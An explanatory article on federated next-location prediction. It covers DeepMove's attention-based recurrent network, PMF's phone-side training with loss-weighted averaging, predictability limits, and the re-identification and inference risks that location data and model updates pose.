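# Federated next-location prediction: DeepMove, PMF and the inference attacks on them

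## Next-location prediction, federated learning and how location data can leak

Next-location prediction estimates where a person will go next from a record of where they have been. Ride-hailing companies want these estimates to anticipate demand for cars, planners want them to relieve traffic, and location-sharing apps use them to recommend places. Most recent predictors are neural networks trained on the movements of thousands of people. DeepMove (2018), by a team led from Tsinghua University, let these networks draw on a person's earlier movements. PMF (2020), by a team that included some of the same researchers, moved the training onto users' phones, so that a central server receives model parameters but never the location records.

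Parameters trained on a person's movements can still contain information about those movements. How much an attacker can recover depends on how the model works, what the phones send and who can see it.

### From coordinates to a score

A location record consists of a user, a place and a time. A trajectory is one person's records in order of time, (l₁, t₁), …, (lₙ, tₙ). The predictor gives each place on a fixed list a probability of being the next one, lₙ₊₁. *DeepMove* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2018) therefore treats the problem as classification, with one class per place.

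Phones report latitude and longitude, so researchers first have to divide the map into discrete locations. In *PMF*, Feng, Rong and colleagues (2020) laid a grid of 500-metre squares over each city. Using the grid and dropping the least active users reduced their Tokyo data from 67,124 locations to 3,021 numbered cells. Other designs keep the identifier of each point of interest (POI), a named place such as a shop or station. POIs are harder to predict than grid cells and reveal more about a user, because they can distinguish a clinic from the bakery next door. Both teams divided the day into 48 half-hour slots.

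Take an invented commuter in a city of 3,021 cells:

| Time | Slot | Cell | Rank the model had given this cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | 16 | 412 (home) | – |
| 08:50 | 17 | 398 (station) | 1 |
| 09:15 | 18 | 1105 (office) | 1 |
| 12:40 | 25 | 1107 (noodle shop) | 4 |
| 18:20 | 36 | 2260 (a friend's flat) | 31 |

After the 09:15 record, the model might give a probability of 0.35 to the office cell, 0.22 to the station, 0.12 to a shopping street, 0.09 to the noodle shop's cell and 0.07 to home, with the remaining 0.15 spread over 3,016 other cells. The usual measure is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the true next location is among the k most likely predictions. The commuter went to the noodle shop, which ranked fourth, so this case is a miss for top-1 and a hit for top-5. Over the commuter's four moves, top-1 accuracy is 2/4, or 0.50, and top-5 accuracy is 3/4, or 0.75. Distance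 doesn't affect the score, so a prediction one cell off counts the same as one on the far side of the city.

### Sparse check-ins and dense phone records

A check-in is a location record that a user posts on purpose, on an app such as Foursquare. People rarely check in, and the New York Foursquare users in the DeepMove experiments averaged about 18 check-ins in a year. Phones also produce location records during ordinary use. A Chinese social-network app logged a position at every request for a location service. In a month, it collected 15 million records from 5,000 Beijing users, about 3,000 each. Call records note which antenna a phone uses for calls, texts and data. A set covering 1,075 people in Shanghai had around 450 records per person per month.

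Sparse data can omit the places a person visited between two check-ins a day apart, so a model may learn a "move" that nobody made. Dense data record the same place repeatedly while people stay put for hours, so a predictor can do well by copying the current place. Feng and colleagues measured the effect of these repeats on the Beijing records. With the repeats left in, DeepMove reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.694, and a simple Markov model, which only counts how often people go from one place to another, reached 0.595. With the repeats removed, versions of DeepMove scored 0.24 to 0.27. Accuracy figures from different datasets, or from different ways of cleaning the same one, are therefore not comparable.

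The cleaning also favours active users. Both teams dropped anyone with fewer than 10 records, split the remaining records into sessions at long gaps (72 hours for check-ins), and kept only people with at least five sessions of at least five records each. So the published check-in results describe people who post much more than the typical user.

### Inside a neural predictor

Cell numbers are arbitrary labels, so cell 412 isn't necessarily more similar to cell 413 than to cell 2260. The network therefore starts with a location embedding table, a matrix with one row of learned numbers for each location. Whenever a location appears in a trajectory, the network looks up its row. Training adjusts the rows, and locations that play similar roles in people's movements tend to end up with similar rows. In PMF's default set-up, each row has 64 numbers, so the Tokyo table holds about 193,000. The network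 also represents the time slot with a shorter vector, which it joins end to end with the location's row.

A recurrent network then reads the trajectory one record at a time. At each step it combines the new input xₜ with a vector that summarises everything so far, the hidden state:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

The two common versions, LSTM and GRU, add learned "gates" that set how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new input to let in. After the last record, the network turns the hidden state into one score zᵢ for each location, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

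Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three places become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Training compares these probabilities with where the person went next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that place. The noodle shop had a probability of 0.09, so the loss is 2.4. If the probability had been 0.35, the loss would have been 1.0. The gradient lists the slope of this loss for each model parameter, and a training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

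### Why developers pooled people's data

Next-location prediction can be done with only one person's records, so a phone could train a private model without sending any data, but such models predict poorly. In the PMF experiments, Feng and colleagues trained a separate LSTM for each Tokyo user, and these models ranked the correct cell first 13.5% of the time. The same design trained on all users' records reached 21.7%, and DeepMove reached 23.2%. The best single-user method, an older statistical technique known as a hidden Markov model, reached 16.4%.

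The average Tokyo user had 234 records spread over 29 places, far too few to train an embedding table of 193,000 numbers. Other users' records supply the missing examples, since many people have left the same station at the same hour. These records also give the model a basis for predicting a place that this user has never visited. The gain from pooling was smaller in Beijing, where each person's record is dense. The best pooled model scored 0.718 and the best personal one 0.623, a relative gain of 15%, compared with 41% in Tokyo. Sparsity cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Twitter users in Los Angeles had only 34 records each and gained 29%, less than users in Tokyo.

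### One round of federated averaging

Pooling normally means that a company holds everyone's trajectories on its server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed a way for Google and others to train a shared model without collecting the data. They called it federated learning, and their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds:

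1. The server picks a random fraction of the participating phones, the clients, and sends each one the current global model, a list of parameters wₜ.
2. Each chosen phone trains that model on its own records. It splits them into batches, computes the gradient for each batch and takes a step, w ← w − η · gradient, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. It may go through its records once or several times.
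3. The phone sends back its new parameters, wₖ for phone k. This is its update.
4. The server forms the next global model as a weighted average, wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ, where nₖ is the number of records on phone k and n is the total over the chosen phones.

Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 records and return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for some parameter. The parameter's new global value is the average weighted by record count, 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44.

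The local training in step 2 saves communication, which is scarce when phones join in only while charging and on wi-fi. With it, McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with a single gradient step per round. When they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random parameters, the result was poor, but averaging two models with the same starting point produced a model better than either. Federated averaging gives every phone the same start in each round. Movement data are still difficult for the method because they differ so much between phones. Belal, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Survey of Federated Learning Models for Spatial-Temporal Mobility Applications* that people tied to different regions differ in the destinations a model has to predict for them.

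The server sent wₜ to the phone, so it can subtract the model the phone returns from wₜ and compute exactly how the phone's records changed the model. If the phone took one step on all its records together, dividing this difference by η gives the gradient.

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and will generally contain much less. But they also noted that if a model's inputs are simply the words a user has typed, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words those were. The gradient of a location embedding table could likewise reveal which places appear in a user's data.

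### Why a trajectory without a name is still sensitive

A list of visited places can reveal a person's home and workplace and, according to Belal and colleagues, their religious beliefs, political interests and sexual orientation. Removing names offers little protection. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) measured how many sightings it takes to single out one person's trajectory in fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Four were enough for 95% of people, even with places recorded only to the nearest antenna and times only to the hour. Making the data coarser added little anonymity. Uniqueness fell roughly as the 1/10 power of the resolution, so on that formula, making records ten times coarser reduces uniqueness by only about a fifth.

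Critics objected that 1.5 million people is a small population, and one, El Emam, estimated that uniqueness would drop to about 1% among some 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested his method on data from a million people. The method predicted that two points would single out 30% of them, but the true figure was about 70%. Using their own model, the researchers extrapolated that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million. The lower bound they derived separately was only 22% with four points, rising to 87% with five. When they varied the model's inputs for a population of 20 million, the four-point figure ranged from 43% to 100%.

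YJMob100K, a recent Japanese release covering 100,000 people over 75 days, not only removed names but also replaced coordinates with positions on an unlabelled grid and dates with day numbers. Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025), in *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, recovered both the locations and the dates. They rotated and flipped the grid until its crowded and empty areas lined up with a population map of Nagoya, the best match among Japan's ten largest cities. They dated the records from the sequence of public holidays, and an unexplained slump on day 27 coincided with Typhoon Hagibis. In the restored data, two sightings were enough to single out about 97% of people, and the pair of home and work cells alone was enough for about 68%. A typical next-location predictor also trains on grid cells and half-hour slots.

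Mishra and colleagues singled out trajectories but, on ethical grounds, did not try to name their owners. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, tried to identify people by name, using AI agents that search public web pages and registers. They simulated movement traces around the real home and work addresses of 43 Swiss volunteers. The agents correctly named 18 of the 25 volunteers whom the researchers judged identifiable by hand, and gave one wrong name. An attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average. The agents could narrow each home down to an area about 11 metres across, often small enough to pick out a house, so the result does not apply directly to 500-metre cells. It is more relevant to attacks that recover coordinates.

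### Where an attacker can stand

An attacker is best placed when it can see one client's update separately from the others. Under plain federated averaging, the server's operator can do this in every round, and so can anyone who intercepts the uploads. Feng and colleagues designed PMF with both attackers in mind. Security researchers usually assume that the server is honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the training protocol but tries to learn private data from what it receives.

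The operator sees less if the phones use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of many clients' updates. McMahan and colleagues thought the sum of many gradients from a dense model, in which every input affects most of the parameters, would be harder to attack, though not safe. The sum also hides who did what, so an operator who learns from it that somebody visited a remote village still has to work out which of several hundred people went there.

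Another participant in the training can try to infer private information without access to the server. The owner of a participating phone can keep each global model that arrives and compare it with the previous one. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (Li, Gjoreski et al., 2025) describes two attacks a malicious participant might attempt. Membership inference aims to determine whether a given record or person was in the training data, while property inference aims to recover statistics about the other clients, such as their demographic mix. A participant can also influence the model by uploading doctored parameters.

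The last attacker is an outsider who can only query the finished model, submitting trajectories and reading the predictions. This attacker sees no updates or parameters, but can keep querying for as long as the service runs. Secure aggregation offers no protection here, because it hides the individual updates used to build the model but does not change the model itself.

### What differential privacy promises

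Differential privacy puts a number on how far one entry in a dataset can affect what any of these attackers sees. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training run with added noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one entry. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Whatever the attacker observes would have been almost as likely without the entry, and ε sets how close the two probabilities must be. At ε = 0.1 they can differ by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a very weak formal guarantee. A smaller ε generally requires more noise, which reduces accuracy. Many training methods meet only a looser version of the definition. This version, also set out in the lecture notes *Introduction to Differential Privacy*,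 adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side, so rare outputs may exceed the limit set by ε.

The protection that a given ε provides depends on what counts as an entry. If an entry is a single location record, the guarantee weakens with each record a person adds, because the factors multiply. With ε = 0.1 per record, the bound for all 234 records of an average Tokyo user is exp(23.4), more than ten billion. To protect the person, D and D′ must differ by that person's whole trajectory, which takes far more noise to mask than a single record.

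## DeepMove: a recurrent network that consults a person's history

A recurrent network stores all its past input in one hidden state of fixed size, so it tends to lose information about older records as new ones arrive. Feng and colleagues found that a plain recurrent network predicted less accurately as trajectories grew longer. App users can produce 20 to 100 records in a day, so a weekly habit may only show up after several hundred records.

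DeepMove splits a person's records into the current trajectory and earlier ones. A recurrent network processes only the current trajectory, which covers one day of phone data or one session of check-ins. The model keeps the earlier trajectories as a list of vectors. An attention mechanism, a technique borrowed from machine translation, weights these vectors by how well they match the person's present situation.

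### From records to a hidden state

When the commuter from the earlier example reaches the office on a Tuesday morning, DeepMove goes through each record so far (home, station, office). For each one, it looks up 256 numbers for the location, 16 for the time and 16 for the user, and joins them into one vector xₜ. With about 10,000 locations, the location embedding table holds about 2.6 million numbers. The user's 16 numbers are the only parameters that belong to one person. Everyone absent from the training data shares the identifier 0.

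A gated recurrent unit (GRU) reads these vectors in order. At each step it computes an update gate fₜ and a reset gate rₜ, whose entries lie between 0 and 1:

fₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

rₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

The matrices W and U and the vectors b are learned parameters, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reset gate controls how much of the old hidden state enters a proposed new one, and the update gate then mixes the proposal with the old state:

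gₜ = tanh(W₃xₜ + rₜ ∗ (U₃hₜ₋₁) + b₃)

hₜ = (1 − fₜ) ∗ gₜ + fₜ ∗ hₜ₋₁

Here ∗ multiplies entry by entry. If an entry is 0.5 in the old state and −0.5 in the proposal, and the update gate is 0.8, then the new entry is 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.3. The closer the gate is to 1, the more the new entry keeps of the old value instead of the proposal.

### Attention over earlier records

After the office record, the hidden state hₜ serves as a query against the history. Let s₁, s₂, … be the vectors for earlier records. DeepMove gives each one a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the vectors in proportion to their weights:

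f(hₜ, sᵢ) = tanh(hₜWsᵢ)

αᵢ = exp(f(hₜ, sᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(hₜ, sⱼ))

cₜ = Σᵢ αᵢsᵢ

The result cₜ is called the context vector. W is another learned matrix, which determines what counts as a match. For a small example, let the vectors have two entries, let hₜ = (1, 0.5), and let W leave vectors unchanged. The commuter has three earlier records:

| Earlier record | sᵢ | hₜWsᵢ | Score (tanh) | Weight αᵢ |
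|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:20, office | (0.9, 0.8) | 1.3 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Monday 12:35, noodle shop | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Saturday 20:00, cinema | (−0.8, 0.2) | −0.7 | −0.60 | 0.12 |

The context vector is 0.53 × (0.9, 0.8) + 0.35 × (0.4, 0.2) + 0.12 × (−0.8, 0.2), or about (0.52, 0.52). Monday's records contribute the most to it, and the noodle shop has about a third of the weight.

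The tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1, so no record can outweigh another by more than a factor of e², about 7.4. Among 200 earlier records, a perfect match would receive less than 4% of the total weight even if the other 199 were perfect mismatches. Under the published formulas, DeepMove therefore blends many similar records and cannot retrieve a single one from a long history, which suits habits better than one-off trips.

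The last stage joins the context vector, the hidden state and the embeddings end to end. Fully connected layers, in which every input affects every output, condense the result, and a softmax gives each location its probability. Computing a softmax over 10,000 locations at every training step is slow, so Feng and colleagues used negative sampling, which compares the true next location with a few wrong ones drawn at random. Training adjusts W along with all the other parameters, so past records that help the prediction gain weight without anyone having to label them as relevant.

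### Two ways to encode the history

Feng and colleagues tried two ways of producing the vectors sᵢ. The one that needs less computation groups a person's past visits by time slot in a two-day or one-week calendar and averages the location embeddings in each slot. Averaging worked better than keeping only the most visited location. But this method discards the order of visits, so it cannot record that the noodle shop came straight after the office.

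The other method runs a second recurrent network over the history and keeps its hidden state at every step. Each vector then describes a visit together with what led up to it. This was more accurate and much slower:

| Data | Measure | Slot averages | Second recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai call records | Top-1 accuracy | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| | Running time | about 600 s | about 1,600 s |
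| Beijing app records | Top-1 accuracy | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| | Running time | about 2,600 s | about 11,200 s |

The gain of two or three percentage points required 2.7 to 4.3 times the running time. The DeepMove paper attributes the gain to the order information and to the query and history vectors now both coming from recurrent networks, which makes them easier to compare.

### How much the history adds

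The main experiments used New York check-ins, Beijing app records and Shanghai call records. Feng and colleagues trained the model on the first 80% of each person's trajectory and tested it on the rest, so the results apply to people whose earlier movements were in the training data. Compared with a plain recurrent network, DeepMove's accuracy was on average 31.63% higher on the check-ins, 8.04% higher on the app records and 5.16% higher on the call records. These gains are relative, so at accuracies around 0.25, a gain of 8% is about two percentage points.

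The size of the gain also depends on how much history the plain network receives. Feng and colleagues released their code with a Foursquare sample of just over 800 users and each model's top-1 accuracy on it. A recurrent network scored 0.096 when given short stretches of a trajectory and 0.118 when given the whole trajectory. DeepMove scored 0.133 with slot averages and 0.145 with the second recurrent network. Its best version was 51% better than the plain network with short stretches, but only 23% better than the one with the whole trajectory. Giving an ordinary network more history accounted for nearly half of the improvement from 0.096 to 0.145.

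DeepMove's advantage over the plain network almost disappeared when the researchers left repeated stays in the phone data. It scored 0.694 on the Beijing records, against 0.690 for the plain network, and slightly lower than the plain network in Shanghai, 0.593 against 0.595. Either network can predict a stay by copying the latest location, so attention to last week's records helps only when the person moves.

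### What the model picked up about people's habits

To see which records the attention favoured, Feng and colleagues averaged the weights for a small group of users and plotted them by time of day, from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. The weights were largest where the record and the predicted move fell at similar times. To predict a move at noon, for example, the model drew most on records from around noon on other days. In the Shanghai data, this pattern was stronger between weekend days than between working days. The network receives the time of every record as an input, so it could learn this match quite directly. Because the plots average over several people, they show a shared daily rhythm and would hide habits unique to one person.

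The researchers grouped users by the entropy of their visits, which is high when someone spreads their time over many places. The gain from attention over the plain network rose with entropy. A very regular person's next move is often clear from the current day alone, so their history adds less.

In tests, adding a user identifier clearly improved the plain recurrent network but made almost no difference to DeepMove, probably because a person's past visits already carry the personal information the identifier would supply. Leaving out the identifier would therefore do little to make DeepMove's predictions less personal.

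### What "93% predictable" means

Feng and colleagues wrote that Song et al. (2010) had found 93% of human movements to be predictable, and they presented DeepMove as a step towards that limit. Song et al. made a narrower claim, estimating that no algorithm could correctly predict which antenna a frequent phone user was near in a given hour more than 93% of the time. They used three months of billing records from 50,000 users, later dropping 5,000 whose records had too many gaps. Each antenna covered about 3 square kilometres.

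They derived it from entropy, the average uncertainty, in bits, that remains about a person's next location once the past is known. A typical user had an entropy S of 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing between 2^0.8 = 1.74 equally likely places. Fano's inequality, a result from information theory, converts this into a maximum accuracy Π for someone who moves among N places:

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

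H(Π) = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π)

For N = 64 and Π = 0.93, the two terms on the right of the first line are 0.37 and 0.42, which add up to roughly the observed 0.8 bits. Song et al. did not build a predictor that reached this ceiling, but they found that people were at their most visited antenna for a given hour of the week about 70% of the time.

Much of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, used location data from the phones of 604 participants in a Copenhagen study. At roughly the resolution Song et al. used, predicting "no change" was right 88% of the time, against an estimated ceiling of 95.5%. When they removed the stays and predicted only which place came next, the ceiling fell to 71%, and a Markov model reached 40%.

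In *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016) put the ceiling at 68%. This is weak confirmation, because they drew on the same Copenhagen study. They also found that 20 to 25% of moves led to a place the person had never visited. A predictor cannot find such a place in that person's history, although it may be able to infer it from other people's movements.

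The ceilings are uncertain because they depend on estimates of entropy. Researchers usually estimate entropy from how much a trajectory can be compressed, since regular sequences compress well. Ikanovic and Mollgaard relied on earlier work that found this estimate quickly approaches the true value. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) disputes this, arguing that the estimate converges slowly and is usually too high, especially for short trajectories with many places. An entropy estimate that is too high gives a ceiling that is too low, which a good predictor could exceed. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, still describes the standard calculation as substituting the estimate for the unknown true entropy.

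Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *BER-PEF*, point out that nobody can observe the true ceiling on real data, and that it changes with the definition of a location and the information a predictor receives. They therefore disturb the data in controlled steps and check whether an estimated ceiling falls as it should. DeepMove's 0.24 to 0.27 on phone data without repeats is well below 0.7, but the two figures come from different people, places and recording methods, so the gap doesn't measure how much predictions on the Beijing or Shanghai records could improve.

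### Transformers and language models

Later designs kept the attention and dropped the recurrent network. A Transformer can relate each record in the input directly to the others, without a chain of hidden states. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Evidence-grounded Mobility Prediction with LLM-Driven Agents*, trained DeepMove and a standard Transformer on three sets of phone records. The Transformer's top-1 accuracy was 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points higher on all three.

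Both designs must be trained for a particular city, because they output location numbers that refer only to places in that city. The survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) describes one way to avoid this, by predicting coordinates and then looking up nearby places. Another is to describe a person's movements in words and ask a large language model for the next place, without training it on local trajectories.

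Feng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *AgentMove*, took the second route. The first author had also led the work on DeepMove. AgentMove makes a prediction in four steps:

1. It summarises the person's usual places, active hours and latest visits in text.
2. It converts coordinates into street addresses, and asks the language model to suggest districts, then blocks, streets and named places that the person might visit.
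3. It builds a graph of moves between places from many users' trajectories and picks out likely neighbours of the current location.
4. It gives all of this to the language model, which returns a ranked list of places with reasons.

Using GPT-4o mini, AgentMove reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.230 in São Paulo, where DeepMove scored 0.150. The other results were much closer: 0.185 against 0.175 in Tokyo, 0.190 against 0.175 in Shanghai and 0.160 against 0.165 in Moscow. Calling language models is expensive, so the researchers tested only 200 cases per city. With that few cases, an accuracy near 0.18 has a standard error of about 0.027, and the differences in Tokyo, Shanghai and Moscow are each three cases or fewer. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) reran AgentMove in *ARMove* with the same language model and number of cases, and it scored 0.160 in Tokyo. Their own agent scored 0.232 in Shanghai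 but 0.170 in Tokyo, one case fewer than DeepMove.

Two larger comparisons from 2026 give a mixed picture. Lyu, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Long-Tail POIs*, ran 17 existing methods on the same check-ins, alongside a new one called RECAP. Chen and colleagues tested language-model agents with GPT-5.4, including their own, AgentMob. The table shows top-1 accuracy:

| Test | Data | DeepMove | AgentMove | Best method |
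|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | New York check-ins | 0.153 | 0.163 | RECAP, 0.284 |
| | Tokyo check-ins | 0.181 | 0.127 | RECAP, 0.275 |
| Chen and colleagues | Tokyo phones | 0.721 | 0.642 | Transformer, 0.730 |
| | YJMob100K phones | 0.315 | 0.331 | AgentMob, 0.331 |
| | Shanghai phones | 0.205 | 0.270 | AgentMob, 0.335 |

The high scores on the Tokyo phone data are again due in large part to people staying put. The person did not move in 71.4% of the steps, so copying the current place would probably have scored about as well as DeepMove. The Shanghai data cover only eight days, which gives a trained network little to learn from and favours a language model that already has general knowledge. The agents' knowledge varies by city, however. In the original AgentMove tests, language-model predictors did better in Tokyo, Paris and Sydney than in Nairobi and Cape Town.

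On check-ins from New York and Tokyo, DeepMove scored well below a model that uses only the current place. That model scored 0.229 in New York and 0.246 in Tokyo, and was the strongest existing method in most of the comparisons by Lyu and colleagues. Yet history helped RECAP, which combines a small Transformer with a separate scorer for places the person has visited before. The scorer uses six simple statistics, including how often the person goes to a place and how many hours have passed since the last visit. Adding it raised accuracy in New York from 0.221 to 0.284. People were also most likely to return to a place about a day after their last visit, which fits the daily pattern in DeepMove's attention weights. Past visits contain useful information, but DeepMove seems to extract it poorly from sparse check-ins.

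Language models did best against DeepMove on unusual moves. For steps between two places that never appeared in the training data, AgentMove was right 11.1% of the time in New York and DeepMove 3.9%. Most of these moves ended somewhere the person had been before, and a language model can find that place in the history it receives. *MoveFM-R* (2025) joins a language model to a network trained on movements from several cities. In Chicago, Seattle and Washington, it was more accurate without training on the target city than a DeepMove model trained on each city's full data.

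AgentMove, a language-model predictor, can work without a pooled training set, but it still raises a privacy problem because its prompts contain the person's movement history. In these experiments, the prompts went to commercial services such as OpenAI's. Running the model on the phone would avoid that, but the language-model methods that Lyu and colleagues tested needed 25 to 53 gigabytes of graphics memory. A recurrent network like DeepMove is far smaller, so it is a more realistic candidate for training on the phone.

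## PMF: training the predictor on users' phones

PMF, short for "privacy-preserving mobility prediction framework", applies federated averaging to next-location prediction. When training ends, each phone downloads the final network and makes its own predictions, so its owner's location stays on the phone during both training and use. Feng and colleagues tested PMF with recorded trajectories on simulated phones, not actual devices.

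### The network on each phone

For each record, the phone looks up 64 numbers for the grid cell and 10 for the half-hour slot. It joins them into one vector xₜ and applies tanh to every entry, which keeps the values between −1 and 1. Feng and colleagues also tried feeding in latitude and longitude directly, but this did not clearly improve accuracy. Unlike DeepMove, the network has no vector for each user, so no parameter in the shared model belongs to one person.

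An LSTM then processes these vectors in order. DeepMove's GRU carries only a hidden state from one step to the next, but an LSTM also carries a second vector, the cell state cₜ. Three gates control it. The forget gate fₜ sets how much of the old cell state to keep, the input gate iₜ how much new information to add, and the output gate oₜ how much to show in the hidden state:

iₜ = σ(W₁xₜ + U₁hₜ₋₁ + b₁)

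fₜ = σ(W₂xₜ + U₂hₜ₋₁ + b₂)

oₜ = σ(W₃xₜ + U₃hₜ₋₁ + b₃)

gₜ = tanh(W₄xₜ + U₄hₜ₋₁ + b₄)

cₜ = fₜ ∗ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ∗ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ ∗ tanh(cₜ)

Suppose an entry of the cell state is 0.6 and the new information gₜ is −0.4. With a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.5, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.34. If the output gate is 0.8, the corresponding entry of the hidden state is 0.8 × tanh(0.34), or about 0.26.

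### Two ways to score the next location

Feng and colleagues designed two output stages. The first is a separate projection layer, which multiplies the final hidden state h by a new matrix and adds a constant for each cell:

z = Wh + b

The matrix W has a row of 64 numbers for every cell, and training adjusts these rows separately from the location embedding table. The default design has no such matrix. It scores each cell i by multiplying the cell's own embedding eᵢ with the hidden state, entry by entry, and adding up the products:

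zᵢ = eᵢ · h

This only works if the two vectors have the same length, so both have 64 entries. In either design, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a small example with two entries, let h = (1, 0.5) after the commuter's office record:

| Cell | Embedding eᵢ | Score zᵢ | Probability among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle shop | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| Station | (0.8, −0.4) | 0.6 | 0.26 |
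| Home | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.4 | 0.10 |

With the default output, the Tokyo network has about 230,000 parameters, and the projection layer would add another 196,000. The default was also more accurate in both Tokyo and Los Angeles. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the projection layer needing more training data and a better optimiser than the phones could provide. Sharing one table probably also helps because what the network learns about the noodle shop from people leaving it affects how it scores the shop as a destination.

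The PMF paper also calls the default more secure but doesn't explain why. A likely reason is that it leaves only one table of location-specific numbers to protect.

### Why PMF leaves out DeepMove's attention

Feng and colleagues used a basic network to keep the system simple, and left more advanced models to future work. They gave up little accuracy on their data. With everyone's records pooled on a server, DeepMove beat the plain LSTM by 1.5 percentage points in Tokyo, and the two were about equally accurate in Los Angeles and Beijing.

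Ezequiel, Gjoreski and Langheinrich (2022), in *Federated Learning for Privacy-Aware Human Mobility Modeling*, measured the resources DeepMove would need on a phone. Their version had 109 million parameters, and one pass through the training data took about 13 hours on a powerful PC. A plain GRU network had 0.8 million parameters and took 93 seconds. At four bytes per parameter, each DeepMove upload would be about 437 megabytes, compared with 3 megabytes for the GRU.

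Attention itself adds few parameters. Most of the parameters in networks like these belong to individual places, and the check-in data covered about 69,000 places, so longer vectors per place probably explain most of the difference in size. The training time is harder to avoid because attention has to compare the present situation with every earlier record.

### One training round

A round of PMF follows the same outline as federated averaging, with changes to how the server picks phones, what they train on and how it weights their models:

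1. The server updates a pool of available phones and picks clients from it in turn, a method the PMF paper calls polling. The default is 400 clients per round, about 17% of the Tokyo users.
2. Each client downloads the global model and trains it for one epoch, a single pass through its records, with a learning rate of 0.02. It trains the location embedding table on deliberately noisy copies of the locations and the rest of the network on the true ones, which is PMF's group optimisation.
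3. The client uploads its trained model mₖ and its training loss lₖ.
4. The server divides each loss by the total, βₖ = lₖ / Σⱼ lⱼ, and uses the results as weights for the next global model, M = Σₖ βₖmₖ.

McMahan and colleagues needed many fewer rounds when phones trained for longer before each upload. In the PMF experiments, one epoch before each upload was enough, which Feng and colleagues attribute to the small network and amount of data. Longer local training also lets the phones' models diverge more before the server averages them.

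### What weighting by loss does

In the earlier example of federated averaging, three phones returned 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one parameter, and weighting them by their 100, 300 and 600 records gave 0.44. If their losses are 3, 2 and 1, PMF's weights are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and the average is 0.32. The phone with the fewest records now has half the total weight instead of a tenth.

Feng and colleagues say only that they made this change "for better performance", and they published no comparison with weighting by record count. The mathematics shows what it favours. Let Fₖ be phone k's average loss under the current global model M, and suppose each phone takes a single gradient step of size α. The server's average is then

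Σₖ βₖ(M − α∇Fₖ) = M − (α / Σⱼ Fⱼ) · Σₖ Fₖ∇Fₖ

Because Fₖ∇Fₖ is the gradient of ½Fₖ², each round lowers the sum of the squared losses, whereas ordinary averaging lowers the sum of the losses. Cutting one user's loss from 3.0 to 2.9 reduces ½Fₖ² by 0.295, while cutting another's from 1.0 to 0.9 reduces it by 0.095. Training therefore concentrates on the users whose locations the model predicts badly. This describes PMF only approximately, because its phones take several steps and train part of the network on noisy data.

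Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019) studied a general form of this idea in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*. They raised each device's loss to the power q + 1, so q = 0 gives ordinary federated learning and q = 1 squares the losses. Larger values of q shift more weight to the devices with the highest losses. Across their datasets, the method reduced the variance in accuracy between devices by 45% on average without lowering mean accuracy. They recommend tuning q for each application, whereas PMF's rule in effect fixes it at 1.

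Favouring clients with high losses can also speed up training. In *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020) had the server collect current losses from a random group of clients and train only on those with the highest. Training converged up to three times faster than with random selection. However, their bound on the remaining error includes a term that grows with the differences between clients' data and does not shrink with more rounds, so training may settle on a model other than the one that is best on average. The proof assumes a convex loss with a single lowest point, so it does not strictly cover neural networks.

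Training cannot remove all of the loss on movement data. A taxi driver's next stop depends on the passengers, so the driver's loss might stay at 3 however long training lasts, while a commuter's falls to 0.5. PMF would then give the driver six times the commuter's weight, although the model can learn little more from the driver's records.

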